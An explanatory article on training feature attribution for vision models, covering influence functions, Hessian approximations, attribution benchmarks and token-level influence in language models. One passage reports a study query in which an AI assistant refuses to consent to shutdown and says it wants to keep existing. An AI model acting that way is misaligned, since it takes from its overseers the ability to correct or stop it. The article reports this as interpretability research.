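# Training feature attribution for vision models: tracing a prediction to regions of training images

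## The question: which parts of which training images shaped a prediction

Training feature attribution is a family of methods that explain a machine-learning model's output by identifying the parts of its training examples that influenced it. In a vision model, the examples are images and the parts are pixels or regions. If a model labels a new photograph "horse", for example, these methods aim to find the training photographs that pushed the model towards that label and to draw a heatmap on each one showing the regions responsible. The approach combines the older methods of feature attribution, which scores the parts of the new photograph, and training data attribution, which scores whole training photographs.

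### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as horse, boat and train. The picture is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is a number between 0 and 255 that gives its brightness (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018, *Convolutional neural networks*). A colour pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. *Lecture 3 Loss Functions* (Krishna, 2026) uses an image of this size to introduce the simplest classifier, which multiplies the 3,072 numbers by a table of weights to get 10 class scores. The table's 30,720 entries are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A deep network chains many such steps, with simple non-linear functions in between, and can have millions of parameters. Its last step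 usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training starts from images that people have already labelled. A loss function measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label. The common choice for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class: about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5, and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. The gradient of the loss lists one derivative per parameter, and each derivative measures how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves every parameter a small step the other way:

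w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a parameter, L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a derivative of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the parameter drops by 0.02. The computer repeats this over small batches of training images until the loss is low. Developers then check how the finished model does on a test set of new images that were not used in these updates.

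During training, each image changes the model's parameters in many small steps, and these changes mix with those from every other image. The finished model keeps only the resulting parameters, with no record of which image caused which change. Tracing a prediction back to the training set therefore requires reconstructing the images' effects, which can be done exactly in very simple models but has to be estimated in large ones.

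An analyst can also hold the trained parameters fixed and differentiate the horse score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

What counts as a "part" of an example also matters. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words and usually mean something by themselves, whereas a pixel gets most of its meaning from its arrangement with other pixels. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) give this as the main difficulty in moving from text to images. A patch, a small block of neighbouring pixels, is an intermediate unit. Many newer vision models first cut the image into patches, then turn each patch into a token by putting its pixel values in a single list, as described in MIT's textbook chapter *Transformers*. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels but only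 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A patch may hold an ear or a piece of fence, but its borders follow the grid and can cut through either.

### Feature attribution and training data attribution

Feature attribution scores the parts of one input by how much they matter to the model's output on it. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers one region of the photograph with a grey square, runs the model again and measures how far the score for "horse" falls. Repeating this across the image gives a heatmap that highlights the regions with the largest falls. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that covering regions one at a time misses cases where several regions work together. Methods based on the pixel derivatives need less computation than occlusion because they take only one or a few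 passes through the network, rather than one for every square.

A well-known case comes from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs for testing object recognition. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) drew a heatmap for a horse photograph that a classifier had labelled correctly. The heatmap was strongest on a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. When they edited the watermark out, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it into a different picture, the classifier labelled that picture "horse". The watermark was a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object.

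The heatmap located the shortcut in the test photograph. The reason the classifier relied on it lies in the training data, which a heatmap over one test image does not show. Roughly one fifth of the horse images in PASCAL VOC carry such a watermark, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the challenge's organisers and participants overlooked the watermarks for years. An analyst who sees the marked corner may well guess the cause and look for it, but the cause is harder to guess when the feature is less conspicuous. In Bacha and George's example, a heatmap marks the stripes of a zebra but does not show whether the model learned stripes from pictures of zebras or from some unrelated pattern in the training set.

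A heatmap also cannot mark something missing from a photograph, even when its absence explains the classifier's error. For example, the classifier got the horse photograph wrong after the watermark was edited out.

Training data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on the trained model's output for a given test input. The most literal method is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training image, retrains the model from scratch, and compares the two outputs. Suppose a classifier trained on 5,000 photographs gives a test image a horse probability of 0.90, and training it the same way without one of those photographs gives 0.86. That photograph's score is 0.04. An image gets a negative score if including it lowers the probability, for instance because the model treats it as similar to the test image but it has a different label.

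Scoring all 5,000 photographs this way takes 5,000 further training runs, and *Concept Influence* (2026) describes this much computation as prohibitive even for small models. Most practical methods therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining. Leave-one-out scores have the same weakness as occlusion. If the training set contains two near-identical photographs, removing either one changes little because the model can still learn the same thing from the other, so both can get low scores.

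Suppose the method works and returns a training photograph with a high score for "horse". The photograph shows a horse, a rider, a fence, some grass and a watermark. The score is a single number for the whole image, so we cannot tell from it whether the model learned the horse's shape or the watermark. Someone has to look at the picture and guess, or compare many high-scoring pictures and hope to find a common element.

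That person also can't settle the matter by knowing the training set well, because anyone can count the watermarks in it, but whether a model uses them depends on the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared their watermark-reading classifier, a type that predates deep learning, with a deep network. Averaged over many horse images, the older classifier's heatmaps were strongest along the bottom edge and in the bottom left corner, while the network's were strongest around the middle, where the animals tend to be.

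### The joint question

Bacha and George ask which parts of which training images are most responsible for a model's decision on a given test image. Training feature attribution is an attempt to answer this question. It scores each part of a training example by how much that part contributes to the example's effect on one test output. The usual method is to compute a training-data score for a whole image, then apply feature attribution to that score instead of the model's prediction.

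Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues introduced the term "training feature attribution" to language research in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), where the parts are the words of training texts. Bacha and George adopted the term for vision models in October 2025.

The three kinds of attribution score different things, so they produce different numbers of scores. For one test image and 10,000 training images, all 32-by-32 and in colour, feature attribution yields 3,072 scores, one for each colour value in the test image. Training data attribution yields 10,000, one per training image. Training feature attribution could yield 3,072 for each training image, or about 31 million in total, and a new test image would need a new set. That is too many to inspect, so in practice the analyst first ranks the training images by their whole-image scores, then draws heatmaps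 only for the few at the top or bottom. If the ranking picks irrelevant images, their heatmaps will be irrelevant too.

(Zhang and colleagues also describe component attribution, which scores a model's internal parts, such as neurons or layers. It concerns where in the network a computation happens, which is a separate matter from where in the training data a feature came from.)

The question has stayed open as models have changed. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, raise it for vision-language models, which handle images and text together. They object that existing data attribution treats a training image as a single unit, so an auditor learns which example mattered but not how.

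### A worked example with two features

Bacha and George motivate their method with a model small enough to solve by hand. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which stand in for the pixels of an image, and the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂. All but one of the training points lie on the first axis, where x₂ is zero, so only one point provides information about x₂. They use symbols, but this version uses numbers to make the steps easier to follow. The points on the first axis are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 0), with labels 1, 2 and 2. The squares of their x₁ values add up to 9. The informative point is (0, 2), with label 2.

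The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training has to find the two weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise half the sum of squared errors plus half of λ(w₁² + w₂²), where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Here λ is 1. Since every training point sits on an axis, the problem splits into two separate ones:

- The terms with w₁ are ½ · 9(w₁ − 1)² + ½w₁². Setting the derivative to zero gives 10w₁ = 9, so w₁ = 0.9.
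- The terms with w₂ are ½(2w₂ − 2)² + ½w₂². Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w₂ = 4, so w₂ = 0.8.

At the test point (0, 3), the model predicts 0.9 · 0 + 0.8 · 3 = 2.4. The true value is 3. The prediction is lower because the penalty shrinks the weights towards zero.

The next step is to find out where the 2.4 came from. In ridge regression the prediction is exactly a weighted sum of the training labels, Σ αᵢyᵢ, with

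αᵢ = x\*ᵀ A xᵢ, where A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Here x\* is the test point, xᵢ is a training point, X is the table with the training points as its rows, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix inside the brackets is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective with respect to the parameters. It has 9 + 1 = 10 and 4 + 1 = 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so A has 0.1 and 0.2 on its diagonal. Multiplying A by the test point (0, 3) gives (0, 0.6), so each αᵢ is 0.6 times the second feature of the training point. αᵢ is zero for the three points on the first axis and 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 for the informative point. Multiplying 1.2 by the informative point's label of 2 gives 2.4, the whole prediction.

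Retraining confirms this training data attribution. If we remove the point (0, 2) and retrain, the second weight becomes zero and the prediction drops from 2.4 to 0. Removing any one of the other points instead shifts the first weight a little and leaves the prediction at 2.4.

Training feature attribution divides each αᵢ further, into one term per feature:

βᵢₖ = xᵢₖ · (A x\*)ₖ

For the informative point, the first feature gives 0 · 0 = 0 and the second gives 2 · 0.6 = 1.2. After multiplying by the label, the second feature's share is again 2.4. So the calculation assigns the entire prediction to one feature of one training example. This is correct because no other number in the training inputs is relevant to x₂.

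The layout of the data makes this separation easy, in two ways. The informative point has only one feature that is not zero, so after the whole-example score has singled out the point, no rival feature is left to rule out. And because all the points lie on the axes, A is diagonal and the two features never mix. A small change to the example removes both conveniences. Move the informative point from (0, 2) to (1, 2), where the true rule gives it the label 3, and leave everything else as it was. The Hessian now has 11 and 5 on the diagonal and 2 in the other two places, and A multiplied by the test point is about (−0.118, 0.647). The same formulas then give these shares of the prediction:

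| Source of the contribution | Informative point at (0, 2) | Informative point at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Three points on the first axis, together | 0 | −1.06 |
| Informative point, first feature | 0 | −0.35 |
| Informative point, second feature | 2.40 | 3.88 |
| Prediction at (0, 3) | 2.40 | 2.47 |

The attribution changes even though the prediction hardly does. The points on the first axis now lower the prediction by more than 1, although they contain nothing about x₂ and the test point has an x₁ of zero. This effect is real, because their labels keep the first weight high. A larger first weight accounts for more of the informative point's label of 3, which leaves less for the second weight to account for. The second feature of the informative point still has by far the largest share, but that share exceeds the whole prediction, and a reader has to offset it with the negative shares.

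Photographs are much closer to the second column than to the first. Nearly all their pixels are non-zero, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, which fills the matrix with off-diagonal entries. Deep networks also lack the closed-form solution that makes the shares in the table add up exactly to the prediction. Dividing a deep network's prediction among pixels is therefore an approximation, and its quality has to be tested by experiment.

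## Influence functions: estimating the effect of one training example

An influence function uses gradients and curvature to estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were weighted slightly more or less. It is computed from the trained model, without the retraining that leave-one-out scores require. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) describe it as by far the most widely used and studied data attribution method. In training feature attribution, any error in this whole-image score carries over to the heatmap.

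### Deriving the formula

Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. The goal of training is to find the parameters θ\* that minimise J(θ), the sum of the losses on all the training examples plus any penalty. The derivation below follows *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), except that the paper averages the losses instead of adding them, which puts a factor of 1/N in front of its result.

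1. Give one training example z an extra weight ε. Training now minimises J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ), so the best parameters depend on ε. Write them as θ(ε). Setting ε to 0 gives back θ\*, and setting it to −1 removes the example.
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. This equation holds for every small ε, so the derivative of its left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).
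4. Let f be the output of interest, such as the horse score of a test photograph. By the chain rule, df/dε = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

The last expression is the influence of z on f. From right to left, the gradient of the training loss, taken with the minus sign, gives the direction in which the parameters would move to fit z better. The inverse Hessian shortens that move in directions where the total loss rises steeply and lengthens it where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of f then converts the move into a change in the output.

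A positive influence means that more weight on the example raises the output. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1, which flips the sign, so the predicted change on removal is +∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L. Many papers track the loss on the test example instead of an output like the horse score. In *Under the Influence*, for example, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train) with no minus sign. Their score is positive when removing the training example would raise the test loss, meaning the example helps. They note that Koh and Liang's original formula has the opposite sign because it gives the effect of adding weight.

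The derivation gives the slope at ε = 0. Predicting the effect of removing the example means extrapolating that slope to ε = −1, which isn't a small change.

### The ridge example: an estimate of 0.48 for an effect of 2.4

We can check the estimate against the ridge regression from the previous section, which has an exact answer. This check is a new calculation, not a published result. The trained weights were 0.9 and 0.8, and the prediction at the test point (0, 3) was 2.4. That entire prediction came from the informative point (0, 2), which has the label 2.

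At the informative point the model predicts 0.8 · 2 = 1.6, an error of −0.4. The gradient of half the squared error is the error times the input, which is (0, −0.8). The Hessian has 10 and 5 on its diagonal, so H⁻¹∇L is (0, −0.16). The influence function therefore estimates that removing the point lowers the second weight by 0.16 and the prediction by 3 · 0.16 = 0.48. Retraining without the point lowers the prediction by 2.4, five times as much.

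The estimate is good for small changes in the point's weight and fails as the weight nears zero:

| Weight of the informative point | Exact prediction at (0, 3) | Predicted by the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.97 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 1.92 |

It fails because the curvature changes. Of the 5 in the Hessian, the informative point contributes 4 and the penalty contributes 1. Removing the point leaves only the 1, but the formula still divides by 5. The point's leverage measures how much of the curvature it supplies:

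h = xᵀ H⁻¹ x = 2 · 0.2 · 2 = 0.8

Dividing the estimate by 1 − h gives the exact effect, 0.48 / 0.2 = 2.4. Rubinstein and Hopkins propose this correction for generalised linear models, which include ridge and logistic regression. It is exact for ridge regression because the loss is quadratic.

The shares in the previous section multiplied each training point's coefficient by its label, which gave 1.2 · 2 = 2.4 for the informative point. The influence function instead multiplies the coefficient by the model's remaining error on that point, which gives 1.2 · (−0.4) = −0.48. An example that the model fits almost perfectly has almost no gradient, so its influence is close to zero even if the prediction depends on it entirely. If we lower the penalty from 1 to 0.01, the prediction rises to 2.99, still entirely because of the informative point, but the estimated effect of removing that point shrinks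 to about 0.007.

Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same underestimation on real images. They fitted logistic regressions to features from pretrained networks, with 2,048 features per image, for tasks such as telling dogs from fish (1,800 images) or trucks from cars (9,600 images). They then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, refitted the model, and compared the actual changes with the predicted ones. Influence functions typically predicted too small a change, while the rescaled version stayed close to the actual change. On the dog and fish images, the ordinary version became accurate only with a strong penalty on large weights. Because leverage differs between examples, the correction can change the ranking of training images as well as the size of their scores.

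Near-duplicates, already a weakness of leave-one-out scores, cause a further problem when scores are added up. Suppose the ridge training set has two copies of the informative point. The prediction is now 2.67, and removing either copy lowers it by only 0.27, but removing both lowers it by the full 2.67. The sum of the two single-example scores therefore underestimates their joint effect, even if both scores are exact. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, object more generally that additive scores ignore interactions between examples. They instead score a set of examples by how much more uncertain the model's output becomes when the set is missing.

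### Convergence and damping

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, so that the Hessian has an inverse. Ridge regression has exactly one such minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that deep networks usually violate both conditions. These networks have so many parameters that some combinations of parameter changes leave the loss the same, which gives the Hessian zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero and the curvature can be negative in some directions.

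The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G and then add damping. G keeps the curvature from the loss function and drops the curvature from the network's own non-linearity, so it has no negative eigenvalues. Damping adds a small constant δ to every eigenvalue, so (G + δI)⁻¹ replaces H⁻¹. This mainly affects nearly flat directions. With δ = 0.1, the inverse multiplies the gradient by about 10 instead of 1,000 in a direction with curvature 0.001, and by 0.196 instead of 0.2 in a direction with curvature 5.

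Damping also changes what the formula measures. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the damped formula gives the exact influence for a different problem, the proximal Bregman response function. In this problem, the example gets more weight, but a penalty keeps the model close to its trained state. The result describes a small adjustment to the existing network, which may differ from what a network trained from scratch would do.

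As δ grows, the curvature matters less, until the score only compares the two gradients. Grad-Cos, a common score in vision work, omits the curvature and takes the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

### Avoiding the inverse of the Hessian

The Hessian has one entry for each pair of parameters. For the linear classifier with 30,720 weights, it has about 944 million entries. For a network with 10 million parameters, it has 100 trillion, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to invert a matrix also grows roughly with the cube of its width.

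Iterative solvers avoid writing the matrix down. The formula only needs H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of the test output, and a program can multiply H by a vector for about the cost of an ordinary gradient. One such solver, LiSSA, starts with r = v and repeats

r := v + (I − cH) r

where c is a small constant. The product c · r approaches H⁻¹v. In the second coordinate of the ridge example, the curvature is 5 and v is 3. With c = 0.1, r goes from 3 to 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63 on its way to 6, and 0.1 · 6 = 0.6 is the right answer. Flat directions take much longer. With a curvature of 0.01, the same solver needs about 6,900 steps to come within 0.1%. Hong and colleagues note that these methods often need thousands of steps for decent results.

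The analyst runs the solver once for each test image, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training image. This order reduces computation, because solving separately for 5,000 training images would take 5,000 runs.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the matrix with one that is easy to invert. Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs. It has 500,000 weights, so its own part of the curvature matrix has 250 billion entries. EK-FAC handles it as follows:

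1. Use the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian.
2. Set every entry that links two different layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer, and a program can invert each block separately.
3. Split each block into two small tables. The gradient for a weight is the value coming into the weight times the gradient at the neuron it feeds. Each entry of the block is therefore an average, over the data, of a product of two inputs and two neuron gradients. The method replaces this with the average product of the inputs times the average product of the neuron gradients. For the example layer, this takes one table of 1,000 by 1,000 and one of 500 by 500, and inverting the block only requires inverting these two.
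4. Find the eigenvectors of both tables, which together define a set of directions for the block. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction and use it as the curvature there.
5. To apply the inverse to a gradient, express the gradient in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus δ, and convert back.

K-FAC, the older method, skips the measurement in step 4 and multiplies the eigenvalues of the two tables instead. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives both versions in this form. For example, suppose the input to a single weight is 1 for half of the training images and 0 for the rest, and the neuron gradient is 1 for the same images and 0 for the others. The true curvature is the average of the products, 0.5. K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 0.25, while EK-FAC measures 0.5 directly. The correction fixes only the amount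 of curvature in each direction, not errors in the directions themselves, which come from the eigenvectors of the two tables.

*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) rewrites the formula to avoid the parameter-sized matrix, so the amount of computation grows with the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. This helps when a large model has a small training set, but it works only if a linear approximation describes the model well throughout training.

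### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers need a way to check these approximations against real retraining, and removing one image at a time usually changes too little to measure. The linear datamodeling score removes many images at once:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, for example 100 subsets with half of the images in each.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, preferably several times with different random seeds, and record the average output for the test image.
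3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the images in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs, then average over test images.

A score of 1 means that the attributions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. If four subsets have real outputs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 and predictions of 0.5, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.1, only the middle two are out of order, and the correlation is 0.8. Only the order of the predictions matters, so attribution scores that are all five times too small would give the same correlation. The score also doesn't show which part of an image mattered, since the subsets contain whole images.

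Hong and colleagues used this score to test whether estimating curvature more accurately gives better attributions. They trained small networks on about 1,600 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave higher scores. The full Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix scored highest, followed by the version that treats layers separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

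The largest curvature errors did not always lower the datamodeling score the most. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix caused 3.5% of the total curvature error but 72% of the fall in the score. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5% of the fall. This fits the theory, because the part that Gauss–Newton drops shrinks as the model fits its training data. The differences between methods also narrowed late in training. The networks were tiny and had no convolution or attention, so the ranking may not hold for modern vision models.

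### What the scores estimate in deep networks

Even with a precise inverse Hessian, the formula may not predict the effect of retraining without an example. Earlier tests on deep networks often found almost no correlation between influence scores and real leave-one-out effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that randomness in training explains much of this. Training starts from random parameters and uses the images in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. They propose that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

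To test this, researchers trained a small network 500 times on a table of concrete strengths, then retrained it with each of four examples removed in turn. The correlation between predicted and real outputs was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 90% when averaging over hundreds of runs. This is good evidence that noise can hide a real effect, but the experiment used no images, and the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, a method related to influence functions.

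Unrolled differentiation tracks how sensitive the parameters are to the weight of one example throughout training. At each step it multiplies the current sensitivity by (I − ηH), where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian for that batch, and adds the example's gradient if the example is in the batch. This recursion is nearly the same as the iterative solver's, so over a long run the sensitivity approaches H⁻¹∇L, the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this that does not require a single minimum, but assumes that training settles into a local minimum and that the example's gradient does not point along that minimum's flat directions. On the concrete data, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

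They also trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and removed the 5,000 training images that influence functions scored as most harmful. Accuracy improved when they chose the images separately for each model, and improved more on average when they averaged the scores over 10 models with different random seeds. An influence score from a single network therefore partly reflects that network's random seed, and so would a heatmap made from it.

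The distributional view also makes "influence" ambiguous, because removing training data can shift a model's average output or change the spread of outputs between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of a handwritten-digit classifier's training data by the size of each effect. Only 11% of the subsets in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other.

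Following the training run avoids the need for convergence but brings errors of its own. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traced the largest avoidable error to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining in which the example was missing from a single update. These are the rank correlations for two networks trained on handwritten digits:

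| Network | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

The right formula improves the scores in every row, but they are still poor at the highest learning rate. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear. This error grows with step size and accumulates over the rest of the run, so the scores are least reliable for images the model saw early in training.

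*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that some methods disagree because they estimate different quantities, not because any of them is wrong. An influence score depends on which output we measure, what we do to the training example, and how the model then responds. Gradient similarity corresponds to taking one extra training step on the example. An influence function corresponds to giving the example slightly more weight and training to a new minimum nearby. Leave-one-out removes the example and retrains the model.

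They tested this on a logistic regression for small images of clothing, where they could compute the answers accurately. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings for one extra step and for the inverse Hessian had a τ of 0.043 on the clothing images and 0.058 in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Changing the output from the test loss to the score of the correct class gave 0.408 on the clothing images and 0.501 on CIFAR-10. Approximation error still matters once these choices are fixed, because the influence function's ranking moved further from the exact one as the change in the example's weight grew, much as in the ridge table.

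This is a problem for anyone who uses a gradient-similarity score as a faster substitute for leave-one-out retraining, since the two can rank the same images very differently. This difference doesn't show which ranking is more useful, so Li and colleagues tested that by training a larger network, ResNet-18, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images after giving 20% of them wrong labels. They computed influence scores using 5,000 correctly labelled images as the test set, then counted how many of the 10% of training images scored as most harmful had wrong labels. In a random selection, about 20% would.

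| Method | Output: loss | Output: score of the correct class | Output: lead over the next-best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| Gradient similarity summed over training (TracIn) | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence function with LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |

No output is best for every method, and the loss, the usual default, is never clearly the best. Removing the 10% of images that TracIn ranked as most harmful and retraining the model raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the output was the score of the correct class, but by only 1.1 points when it was the loss.

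## Token-level influence in language models

A language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its training loss has one term for every token it predicts, so an influence score for a whole text splits into one score per token. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used this split on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied with influence functions were vision transformers with 300 million parameters.

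### Splitting the score

For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, the loss is

L = L₁ + … + L_T, where Lₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the influence formula multiplies the training gradient by a fixed vector. The influence is therefore also a sum:

−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L = Σₜ (−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lₜ)

In language models, the output f is usually the log-probability of a completion after a prompt. Suppose f is the log-probability of "Washington" after "The first president was", and a training text consists of the three tokens "first president Washington". To keep the numbers small, let the model have only two parameters, and let H⁻¹∇f be (2, 1). Multiplying each token's gradient by this vector and flipping the sign gives its influence:

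| Token the model has to predict | Gradient of its loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| first | (0.1, −0.2) | 0 |
| president | (0.2, −0.3) | −0.1 |
| Washington | (−0.3, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| Whole text | (0, −0.6) | 0.6 |

Splitting the score by token adds no approximation to those already in the whole-text score. However, the 0.7 is the share for predicting "Washington" after "first president", not for the word by itself. In "my dentist Washington", the last token would have a different gradient and a different share. A token's share also isn't the effect of deleting it, because deleting "president" would remove its −0.1 but also change the term for "Washington".

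Most of the heatmaps by Grosse and colleagues use a slightly different split. The network applies the same weights at every position in the text, and the researchers split the gradient according to the position where it arises. The shares add up to the same total, but each position takes in one token and predicts the next, so the heatmap marks the token before the predicted one. In a text containing "President George Washington", the credit for predicting "George" appears on "President".

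Attention makes these shares harder to interpret because it passes information between positions. The values at one position contain information from earlier tokens, and the gradient there contains errors from later predictions. If a network collects information about a sentence at the full stop, the full stop may get the highest score even though deleting it would change little.

They also scored each token separately as a prediction and as an input. The prediction score is the split in the table. The input score measures how the text's influence changes when the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, is made slightly larger or smaller. For the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential training text contained the same statement. In that text, "Water" scored highest as an input and "hydrogen" scored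 highest as a prediction. The simpler heatmaps could locate an influential phrase or sentence, but the signs of individual tokens were hard to interpret.

### Word overlap and abstract similarity

EK-FAC made the inverse Hessian practical at this scale, but computing a gradient for every training text would still take about as much compute as training the model, and each new query would require doing it again. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which misses any influential texts that share few words with it. The other compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compared each training gradient with many queries at once. For most experiments they used the second method and searched at least 10 million texts, a fraction of the training set.

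The most influential training texts changed with the size of the model. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, the smaller model's top texts included a court case about the clips on an elevator, while the larger model's worked through other mathematics problems.

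Influence also crossed languages more easily in larger models. In the smallest model, English texts that influenced an English query had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but this influence increased with model size.

These findings come mostly from reading the top-ranked texts for selected queries. The scores cover only the feed-forward layers of pretrained models, and Grosse and colleagues checked them against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining. They also excluded texts whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens because many of these looked irrelevant, but they did not establish whether such scores were errors. This may have removed real evidence, since later work found that the relevant signal is often concentrated on a few tokens.

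In experiments on word order, they tested the scores more directly by editing a training text and recomputing its influence. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", completed with the invented name "Zorald Pfaff". Rewording the training sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the description. Putting the name first lowered the influence considerably. Deleting the description from this reversed sentence then changed nothing, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

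Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network represents words it has read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so an update to one representation doesn't reach the other. Influence functions only describe small changes around the trained model, so the effect could have been a limitation of the method. But later in 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported the same asymmetry in actual fine-tuning. They found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and called this the reversal curse.

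### Finding artifacts in text classifiers

A text classifier assigns one label to a whole text, so its loss has one term and there is no sum over predicted tokens to split. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already dealt with this case in 2021 by applying feature attribution to each training text's score I, for example by taking the gradient of I with respect to the words of the training text:

∇ₓ I(test text, training text x)

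A word scores highly if a small change to its embedding would change the influence a lot. With plain gradients, the word scores need not add up to the score of the text, because they measure sensitivity rather than each word's share of the influence.

The aim was to find artifacts, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but not in the task the data should represent. A shortcut is an artifact that the model has learned to use. The method for finding single-word artifacts was to take the top and bottom 10% of training texts for a test example, pick the highest-scoring word in each, and count which words came up most often. Finding broader patterns requires a person to read the heatmaps.

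The first case was film reviews, some of which contain a rating such as "8/10". Inverting the rating in the test reviews flipped 34% of a BERT classifier's predictions, so the model relied on it. A method succeeded if a number from 1 to 10 appeared among its top five words for a test review. Combining influence scores with gradients succeeded for 98% of the reviews, compared with 78% for the best method that looked only at the test review. The test somewhat favours all of these methods, because every test review contained a rating.

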